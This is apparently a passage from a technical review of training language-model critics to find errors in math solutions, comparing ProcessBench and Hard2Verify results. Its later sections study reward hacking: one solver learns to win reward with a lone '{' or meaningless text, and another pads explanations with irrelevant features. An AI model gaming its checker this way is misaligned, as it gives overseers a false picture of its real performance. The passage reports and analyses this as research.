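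GenRM made a bigger jump, from grade-school problems to MATH. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote critiques of GSM8K solutions with the help of a reference solution, and Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained a 9B model on the critiques that reached correct verdicts. When this critic chose the best of 32 solutions to each MATH500 problem, 44.6% of its choices were right, compared with 28% for a single solution. It matched the best result of the scorer without written reasoning using 5 solutions instead of 32, or 6.4 times fewer. This did not reduce total computation, because the critic wrote 32 critiques of each solution, or 160 for the 5 solutions.

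GenRM's lead over the scorer also grew with difficulty on a set of multiple-choice questions, from 0.5 points in elementary mathematics to 3.5 in abstract algebra. In a separate test, a critic learned to check solutions to two tasks, joining the last letters of words and sorting words, on lists of two to four words. On lists of five and six words, it chose solutions almost as well as a perfect judge. This is encouraging, but a program wrote the critic's training critiques, so they contained no mistakes.

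Neither study trained a critic with reinforcement learning or tested whether its models could locate errors in harder solutions, which is more demanding than choosing among them.

A newer experiment, in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), suggests how much is lost when the training data leaves out hard problems. It used a 7B verifier's scores to weight a vote among solutions. An ordinary vote solved 42.9% of the hard problems. The weighted vote solved 46.2% when the verifier had trained on easy and medium problems, and 53.4% when its training also included hard ones. Training on only easy and medium problems therefore gave about 31% of the gain from training on all three levels. A verifier trained only on hard problems did about as well on them as the one trained on all three, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more data. However, the easy-and-medium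 result comes from a single training run, and formal geometry may not be typical of other mathematics.

### ProcessBench scores by difficulty

ProcessBench measures error location at four levels of difficulty. Fan and colleagues report these F1 scores, from which the gains follow by subtraction:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
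| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SCAN | 81.3 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct after TIPS | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| *Gain from TIPS* | 19.8 | 13.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking after TIPS | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
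| *Gain from TIPS* | 37.4 | 17.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |

The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels falls from 62.5 on GSM8K to 7.7 on Omni-MATH. Poor labels on harder problems are a more likely cause than a failure to transfer. The score has already halved on MATH, even though the Math-Shepherd data includes MATH problems, and the same base model did much better on the harder problems after training on human labels for MATH problems alone.

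SCAN and TIPS are more comparable because both started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used solutions to MATH training problems. TIPS leads by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 13.9 on MATH, 22.5 on OlympiadBench and 24.0 on Omni-MATH. The SCAN scorer does worse than the untrained, prompted model on both olympiad-level subsets. SCAN differs from TIPS in its labels and in scoring steps without written reasoning, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the gap. But it does show that success on GSM8K poorly predicts success on olympiad problems.

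TIPS trained only on MATH problems, and both of its models also improved on Omni-MATH. The Instruct model gained less there than on MATH (10.9 points, compared with 13.9), while the Thinking model gained more (20.6, compared with 17.6), so how well the training transfers seems to depend on the starting model. The Thinking model's larger gain on Omni-MATH overstates how well its training transferred, because it had more room to improve there than on MATH. Training closed 59% of the distance between its starting score and 100 on MATH and 51% on Omni-MATH, compared with 44% and 26% for the Instruct model. If whatever held down the Thinking model's grade-school score before training also affected its olympiad scores, some of those gains are inflated too.

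These results show transfer from one level of competition mathematics to the next. MATH is harder than grade-school material, and its hardest problems are fairly close to the easier olympiad ones. The olympiad-level solutions in ProcessBench came from models of 2024 or earlier. Wang, Singh and colleagues also point out that the problems have been public for years, so a critic may have seen some of them with their solutions.

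### A harder test

*Hard2Verify*, published in October 2025, reduces both problems. Researchers at Salesforce took 80 problems from olympiads and other competitions, nearly all published in 2024 or 2025. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions and kept 200. A team of 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and the labels then went through three rounds of review.

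Under the strict annotation rules, a step is wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, skips a necessary case, or uses a theorem whose conditions don't hold. The annotators found 42% of the steps wrong, and about four in five solutions contained an error. By the developers' count, 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench, so a critic can seldom rely on knowing the final answer.

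The developers tested 29 models, including six trained process reward models. One of the tasks is to name the first wrong step, with the same F1 measure as ProcessBench. GPT-5 did best, with 69.7. Several models that had done well on ProcessBench did badly:

| Model | ProcessBench F1 | *Hard2Verify* F1, first error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 74.3 | 26.0 |
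| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |

(The percentages behind the scores of the three process reward models fit a set of about 100 solutions, not 200, so these models may have judged only part of the benchmark.)

The process reward models in the table output scores without written reasoning, and the 29 models don't include RL Tango or any similar critic, so the results don't directly test critics trained with the verdict-agreement reward. TIPS came out almost a year later, and Fan and colleagues report no score on *Hard2Verify*. The nearest hint comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 50.5 on *Hard2Verify*, while a later version scored 80.3 on ProcessBench. If TIPS-trained critics follow the same pattern, they too will score much lower on *Hard2Verify*.

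Weak models failed mainly by accepting almost everything. When asked to label every step, GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps and GPT-4.1 caught 14%, although both accepted at least 94% of the correct steps. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct caught 10% of the wrong steps. The ranking roughly follows how well the models solve very hard problems, so the developers suggest that checking may require some minimum solving ability. This would fit with TIPS, where results depended on the starting model.

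Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with models wrongly rejecting more solutions as problems got harder. The difference may arise because proofs have no final answer, so a critic can't reject a fluent argument for disagreeing with its own wrong answer.

Two of the printed examples show the kind of gap that the models overlook. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro proves that an equality holds at a single point and then treats it as an identity between polynomials. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 covers the case where a certain integer is odd but omits the even case. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted both steps. A solution with such gaps can still reach the right answer, so training on answer-checked labels may teach a critic little about missing arguments, even if the training problems are hard.

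Scores also depend on the prompt. When the developers asked models to label every step and took the first "wrong" label as the error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Additional reasoning improved scores more consistently. When labelling every step, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest.

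### Later scores on Hard2Verify

In August 2026, Wang, Singh and colleagues published results for newer models, again for labelling every step. With a prompt like the original one, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8 the year before. With the team's own, more detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Scores from the new prompt aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because gpt-oss-120b scored only 65 to 69 with it. Most of the newer models still accept too many wrong steps. Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of them, and the open model Gemma 4 31B caught 34.7%.

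Combining several critiques raised the score a lot. It reached 82.3 when three copies of gpt-oss-120b each listed the errors they found and then debated them, at about a sixth of the cost of one pass with Opus 4.6. Most of the benefit came from collecting more objections. Flagging every step that any copy had flagged scored 80.2, while a majority vote scored only 67.4, so on hard solutions one attempt often finds a real error that the others miss.

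*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a *Hard2Verify* result for a system with a component trained by reinforcement learning. In this system, OSVerify, one model proposes errors and a validator checks them. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions it rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the sound ones:

| Version, based on gpt-oss-120b | Putnam problems | *Hard2Verify* | First Proof problems |
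|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained validator | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| Validator trained with GRPO | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

Training the validator helped a lot on the Putnam problems, slightly on First Proof, whose problems the training data excluded, and not at all on *Hard2Verify*. The differences on First Proof and *Hard2Verify* are only two or three flawed solutions each. *Hard2Verify* also has just 37 sound solutions, so the 5% limit allows one false rejection. The validator learned from labelled errors, so these results are direct evidence about training a checker of objections, but only indirect evidence about answer-checked labels.

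### Training on grade-school problems alone

None of these experiments trains a critic by reinforcement learning on grade-school problems alone and then tests whether it can locate errors in olympiad solutions. GenRM used grade-school problems but trained by imitation, while TIPS used reinforcement learning on MATH.

The experiment would need fairly little compute and data, since Fan and colleagues used only eight GPUs and 3,200 solutions. Researchers could use the same training method to produce three critics, one trained on solutions to GSM8K problems, one on solutions to MATH problems and one on solutions to olympiad problems that appear in neither benchmark. They would test each critic on every part of ProcessBench and on *Hard2Verify*. The most useful result would be the GSM8K-trained critic's gain on Omni-MATH as a percentage of the olympiad-trained critic's gain. This would correspond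 to the 31% figure for geometry.

For a fair comparison, the researchers should match the number of groups with mixed verdicts rather than the number of solutions, because the critic would learn nothing from the many unanimous groups on easy problems. Strong solvers make few mistakes on GSM8K, so many of the wrong solutions would have to come from weak solvers, whose errors are easier to catch. Another version of the critic, rewarded only for well-formed output, would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

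The 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning should be scored separately. If the critic has to judge each solution as a whole, answer-checked olympiad labels will often penalise it for reporting a real flaw, while GSM8K labels rarely will. A critic trained on school problems might therefore find fewer errors in olympiad solutions overall than one trained on olympiad problems, but more of the errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

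## How well the reported gains hold up

A critic is worth training only if it does better than an existing model prompted to criticise solutions. The gains from RefCritic and TIPS look smaller in that comparison than in the before-and-after scores.

### Trained critics and untrained reasoning models

Tang and colleagues tested both RefCritic critics on ProcessBench in 2025, along with several untrained models. These are the average F1 scores:

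| Model | Prompted as a critic | After RefCritic training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 49.7 | 68.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 68.8 | 77.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 67.5 | – |

Training raised the Qwen2.5 critic's score by 18.3 points, but the R1-distilled model of the same size scored slightly higher without critic training, and even the 7B version came within a point of the trained Qwen2.5 critic. The distilled models had learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen2.5 critic probably learned something similar during reinforcement learning, since its critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. The 14B distilled model could already reason at length, so its 8.3-point gain is better evidence that critic training helps.

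That gain also took more computation. The distilled critic's outputs grew from about 3,000 tokens to 8,000 with reinforcement learning, so one critique now uses about as many tokens as 2.7 did before. In a fair comparison, the critic without reinforcement learning would write two or three critiques of each solution and combine them. Averaging eight critiques added about 5 points to the score of GenPRM's 7B critic, so combining two or three might recover part of the 8.3-point gain, though probably not all of it.

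It's also unclear which stage of RefCritic's training produced the gain, because Tang and colleagues give ProcessBench scores only for the finished critics.

Prompting a larger model is also an alternative to TIPS. In tests by Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 80.3 with prompting alone, above the TIPS-trained Instruct model (77.7) but below the TIPS-trained Thinking model (85.2). It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it needs roughly as much computation per token as the 4B critics, but far more memory. A developer with enough memory could therefore skip training and still do better than the trained Instruct model. Training the 30B model with TIPS would show whether the method still helps a model that starts at 80.

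Fan and colleagues' comparison with frontier models doesn't establish that a trained 4B critic finds errors better than the best current models, because they don't say how much reasoning they allowed the newer models. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus scored well below o1-mini, and it would be surprising if o1-mini were the better critic. Its score matches the one that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, so Fan and colleagues presumably copied it, and the prompts may have differed.

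### Why the Thinking model started so low

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 60.3, or 3.5 points less than the Instruct version, even though it solves far more competition problems. Almost all of the deficit comes from the grade-school problems in GSM8K, where the Thinking version was 12.7 points behind. It was also 4.1 points behind on OlympiadBench, but slightly ahead on MATH and Omni-MATH.

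A limit on output length doesn't explain a deficit concentrated in the shortest solutions. Such a limit could lower the score if the model ran out of tokens before giving its labels, but this should affect olympiad problems most, because their solutions are longer and harder to check. Fan and colleagues capped outputs at 16,000 tokens in training and don't state a limit for the tests.

Formatting errors are another possible explanation, because the critic has to end with a block of JSON, a structured data format, that labels every paragraph exactly once. If unusable outputs count as wrong answers and are equally common for sound and flawed solutions, F1 falls in proportion to their share. To account for the whole difference between the untrained and trained scores, 42% of the untrained model's outputs would have to be unusable on GSM8K, 20% on MATH and 26% on Omni-MATH. There is no obvious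 reason for the model to break the format about twice as often on GSM8K as on MATH, which has harder problems.

The untrained model may instead have been too strict. Its prompt includes an instruction to reject any paragraph that is "unsupported", and grade-school solutions often leave out unnecessary justifications. A critic that located 85% of first errors but accepted only 38% of sound solutions would score about 52, close to the Thinking model's 52.1 on GSM8K.

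This explanation also fits the model's good results in choosing among solutions (described below), where its verdict on the final answer matters more than its step labels. The question is still open, but Fan and colleagues could settle it by publishing the share of unusable outputs and the two accuracies behind each F1 score.

If strictness was the problem, TIPS partly taught the model how strict to be, which is useful, but a better prompt might have done some of the same. Leaving out GSM8K lowers the average gain only from 24.9 points to 20.7, so the anomalous GSM8K result alone explains little of the gain. The larger uncertainty is whether the same strictness also lowered the other three scores.

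### Better error location, similar choices

Fan and colleagues also tested whether their critics help select correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in five benchmarks. A critic kept the solutions whose final answers it judged correct, then chose the one with the largest share of steps it had marked correct.

| Method of choosing | ProcessBench F1 | Chosen answers that are right (%) |
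|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct after TIPS | 77.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | 60.3 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking after TIPS | 85.2 | 73.3 |
| A perfect chooser | – | 78.1 |

Prompting the untrained Thinking model improved on the majority vote by 5.0 points. Although training raised the model's F1 by 24.9 points, it added only 0.5 points to this improvement. Most of that 0.5 comes from Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate science questions, where the trained critic chose about four more correct answers than the untrained one.

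A perfect chooser would have scored 5.3 points more than the untrained Thinking model, and training closed about a tenth of that gap. But choosing a right answer depends mainly on judging whether the final answer is correct, and a model that can solve most of the problems may do that well without locating errors. A critic also earns no credit on this test for noticing that a right answer came from flawed reasoning. If the untrained model was a better critic than its score of 60.3 indicates, that would also help explain why training changed so little.

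The small gain therefore doesn't show that TIPS failed to improve error location, but it does mean that developers who only want right answers have little reason to train this critic. They might do better to have the Thinking model solve the problems, since it is almost certainly a much stronger solver than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trained critic is more useful to someone who needs to know where a solution goes wrong.

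### What 30 problems can show

Before a majority vote, RefCritic's critics discard every solution whose final answer they judge wrong. In the table below, each solver is paired with a critic built from the same model. The vote is over 64 solutions for the two AIME tests and 16 for OlympiadBench, and scores are in percent.

| Solver | Test | No critic | Prompted critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
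| Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 22.7 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2024 | 16.6 | 21.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | OlympiadBench | 53.6 | 54.0 | 59.2 |
| R1-distilled 14B | AIME 2025 | 62.0 | 62.9 | 68.1 |
| R1-distilled 14B | AIME 2024 | 80.1 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| R1-distilled 14B | OlympiadBench | 83.3 | 83.3 | 84.7 |

Tang and colleagues emphasise an average gain of 3.6 points on AIME 2025, based on gains of 1.1 points for the Qwen2.5 solver and 6.1 for the distilled one. The test has only 30 problems, so Qwen2.5 gained about a third of a problem and the distilled model slightly less than two.

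The score can include fractions of a problem because Tang and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 random draws from a pool of 128 solutions to each problem. Averaging makes the score more precise for these 30 problems and this pool, but it doesn't make the problems more representative. The draws also aren't independent, since two random sets of 64 from the same pool share half their solutions on average.

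A sign test gives a rough idea of how much evidence 30 problems can provide. It counts the problems that a critic changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, then calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. If no answers change for the worse, that probability is about 3% for six changes for the better and about 6% for five. A set of 30 problems can therefore detect an improvement of 20 points if the critic makes no right answers wrong, but it can't confirm one of 1.1 or even 6.1 points.

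The trained critic does better in all six rows, which is better evidence than any single row. OlympiadBench is much larger than the AIME tests, so the Qwen2.5 solver's 5.6-point gain there is more convincing. But for the distilled solver on AIME 2024, a prompted critic gives almost all of the benefit.

On AIME 2025, eight solutions filtered by the distilled critic scored 65.2%, compared with 62.0% for an ordinary vote over 64 solutions. Filtering also uses less computation than the larger vote if a critique is less than seven times as long as a solution. With the Qwen2.5 critic, eight filtered solutions scored 21.5%, below the 23.3% from an ordinary vote over 64.

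Tang and colleagues also used the distilled critic to filter solutions from QwQ-32B, a stronger model. Filtering raised the accuracy of a vote over 32 solutions by 1.5 points on AIME 2025, which is equivalent to less than half a problem. This gain is too small to show that a weaker critic can supervise a stronger solver.

### Scores from different papers

A gap of a few points between critics from different papers may come from the testing procedure alone. ThinkPRM-14B scored 63.3 on ProcessBench when Tang and colleagues tested it, but 59.1 in Fan and colleagues' table. On the MATH subset, its scores were 71.4 and 64.0. Other repeated measurements agree more closely. DeepCritic-7B scored 65.6 in the RefCritic comparison and 66.3 in its developers' own tests, and a prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 60.2 in one paper and 61.2 in another.

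RefCritic's critics write comments in prose, so its procedure adds an unusual step in which a second model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads the solution and the critique and extracts the number of the first wrong step. Tang and colleagues did this for every critic they tested. The second model might misread a good critique, which would lower the score. It might also supply a location that a vague critique lacks, because it can see the solution. DeepCritic's two similar scores suggest that extraction changes little for critiques that go through the steps in order, but RefCritic's critiques may be less explicit. Checking a sample by hand would show how often the extracted number matches the critique.

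The RefCritic paper's ProcessBench table also contains a more serious mistake. It lists a score of 56.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained on filtered step labels, but that model scored 73.5. The numbers in that row belong to the model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, with the OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH scores swapped. The swap doesn't affect the average, but the wrong name changes the comparison.

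Tang and colleagues write that their critics outperform methods that use step labels. With the correct score, the R1-distilled critic leads this 7B model by 3.6 points instead of 20.6, and the Qwen2.5 critic trails it by 5.5. (The scores that Tang and colleagues measured themselves are higher on OlympiadBench than on Omni-MATH, as in most other papers, so the swap probably affects only the rows they copied.)

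### Contamination and repeated runs

If a model's pretraining data included ProcessBench's public problems, this should inflate its scores as a critic both before and after reinforcement learning, and so affect the gain less than the scores themselves. But reinforcement learning could also teach the critic to rely on remembered answers in its verdicts, which could inflate the gain.

A separate concern is that the critic's training data could include test problems. Fan and colleagues trained on problems from the MATH training set, which is designed not to overlap with the MATH test set. For their agent experiments, they also removed training tasks whose wording closely matched the benchmark's, but they don't describe a similar check for math. Tang and colleagues selected about 120,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large collection that includes many competition problems. They removed duplicates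 within the collection but don't mention removing problems that appear in their tests.

Neither paper reports how much ProcessBench scores vary between training runs, so an unusually good run could account for a few points of the gains. The limited number of test solutions alone gives the average F1 a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way for a critic that scores about 80. TIPS's gains are far larger than that, but its trained Instruct model (77.7) is indistinguishable from GenPRM-32B (77.6).

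The general finding that critics can get better at locating errors without step labels has more support than any single score. RefCritic and TIPS both found this, though they come from different groups and use different data. Fan and colleagues also found gains in several model families. However, RefCritic is only a partial replication because it also rewards repairs, and TIPS dates from September 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat it.

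### Searching with an imperfect scorer

ProcessBench solutions come from models that were never trained against the critic being tested. But when a developer uses a critic to choose among many solutions or to reward a solver, the process favours solutions the critic wrongly accepts. Suppose a solver gets a hard problem right 1% of the time, and a critic accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. About 92% of the accepted solutions are then wrong, and sampling more solutions doesn't lower that share.

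Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a search method in which a scorer's mistakes are especially harmful. A 7B model writes several possible next steps, a scorer ranks the partial solutions, and only the highest-ranked ones continue. Yu and colleagues compared this with sampling the same number of complete solutions independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct final answer among the completed solutions.

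On level 4 MATH problems, search guided by a process reward model had 13.5% higher coverage than independent sampling with one solution, but 43.8% lower coverage with 32. With outcome-trained scorers, 77% to 89% of failed searches had discarded every promising partial solution at some point. Independent sampling avoids this risk because it keeps every sample regardless of its score.

Coverage somewhat exaggerates the problem for a developer without an answer key, who still has to pick one of the 32 solutions. Like modern critics, the scorers judge steps or partial solutions, but they output numbers without written reasoning, and the process reward models learned from Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels. A critic that scores around 80 on ProcessBench should discard fewer good solutions.

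RefCritic's voting results are less discouraging. The distilled critic's advantage on AIME 2025 grew from 3.6 points with eight solutions to 6.1 with 64. The advantage also grew on the other tests, except for the Qwen2.5 critic on AIME 2025, where it shrank from 2.3 points to 1.1. Voting after filtering is safer than search because the critic judges only finished solutions, and a wrong answer wins only if many of the accepted solutions share it.

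### Training a solver against a checker

Training gives a solver many more chances to find a checker's mistakes. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to solve math problems. A rule-based checker compared each final answer with the reference answer, and a 1.5B language model rechecked any answer that the first checker rejected.

With an untrained second checker, the solver's average reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone. Huang and colleagues then trained the second checker, which made it more accurate on ordinary answers. But after about 450 training steps, the solver's reward rose sharply while its answers got worse, as judged by GPT-4o. The solver had learned to give a single symbol such as "{" or a long run of meaningless text, which the trained checker often accepted. With the trained checker, the solver's best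 average was 55.6%, and its performance later collapsed.

The checker's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore didn't predict how reliable it would be as a reward. This is a concern for critics too, because ProcessBench also consists of ordinary solutions. The untrained checker was no safer in principle, because it accepted about 24% of such meaningless symbols in a separate test, but this solver never learned to exploit that.

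Like step-level critics, these checkers write out reasoning before giving a verdict, but they compare a final answer with a reference answer and don't examine the steps. A critic that has to assess every step might easily reject a lone symbol and still accept a long, plausible argument with a gap.

Huang and colleagues recommend checkers that output a judgement without writing anything first, and one such model stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. For critics, this advice conflicts with the TIPS experiment, where the model that output only labels was much worse at locating errors. Yu and colleagues' scorers also write nothing first, and they failed under search. Judging without writing first evidently removes some ways of misleading a checker, but it doesn't make the checker's judgements reliable.

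The evidence on rewarding solvers with a critic's step labels is mixed. RL Tango's solver improved, but the labels had so little weight in its reward, and training was so short at 200 updates, that the solver had little incentive or time to exploit them. In the ScalePRM experiments, where the labels had a larger weight, the solver soon exploited them.

### When a program can check the reasons

Only an expert can determine whether a math critique's reasons are sound. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can check the reasons. A model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, citing features such as the user's role. The program works out exactly which features determine the decision, so it can score the true quality of every explanation.

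They trained a 4B model for 150 steps with different rewards, and these were some of the results:

| Reward | Reward at the end | True quality of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.731 |
| Exact score for the cited features | – | 0.871 (mean of two runs) |
| Right decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Cited features are sufficient for the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |

Rewarding only the decision is similar to the verdict-agreement reward, with the explanation in place of the critique. The explanations didn't improve. The model nearly always made the right decision from the start, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the outputs in a group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing. In one replication run, the explanations got noticeably worse while the reward stayed close to its maximum.

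This doesn't contradict the TIPS results, because a math critic usually has to reason to reach its verdict, at least early in training. The danger is greater on easy problems, where the verdicts soon become almost perfect.

The last reward in the table led to a different failure. It didn't penalise irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite about eight when three would do. Similarly, a math critic rewarded for naming the real error but not for avoiding false ones could learn to object to as many steps as possible. DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kong and colleagues guard against this by lowering the reward for invented errors.

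Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and software. Rewarding sufficiency made explanations worse than exact scoring did in all ten replication runs, and clearly worse in seven. The effect was less than half as large as in the original experiment, so its direction seems more reliable than its size. It has not been shown for mathematics.

### What the training record can't reveal

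Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the rewards, outputs and other data recorded during training are not enough on their own to reveal such problems. They consider a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. Because training depends on the checker's decisions rather than on whether accepted responses are correct, the record would look the same whether or not some of those responses were wrong.

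If p is the share of responses the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 0.50 to 0.70 during training while q rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The average reward goes up by 0.20, but the share of correct responses falls from 0.45 to 0.42.

The proof treats the correctness of every accepted response as unknown. Moya and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information, which a mathematician can provide by reading the solutions. They prove that audits, which label some accepted responses as correct or wrong, can support a correction that makes errors rarer and correct responses more common.

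A fairly small audit can detect whether a critic accepts flawed solutions. If 5% of the solutions it accepts are flawed, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Grading 60 olympiad-level solutions at 90 minutes each, as in *Hard2Verify*, would take about 90 hours of expert work, and the developer would have to repeat the audit as the solver changes.
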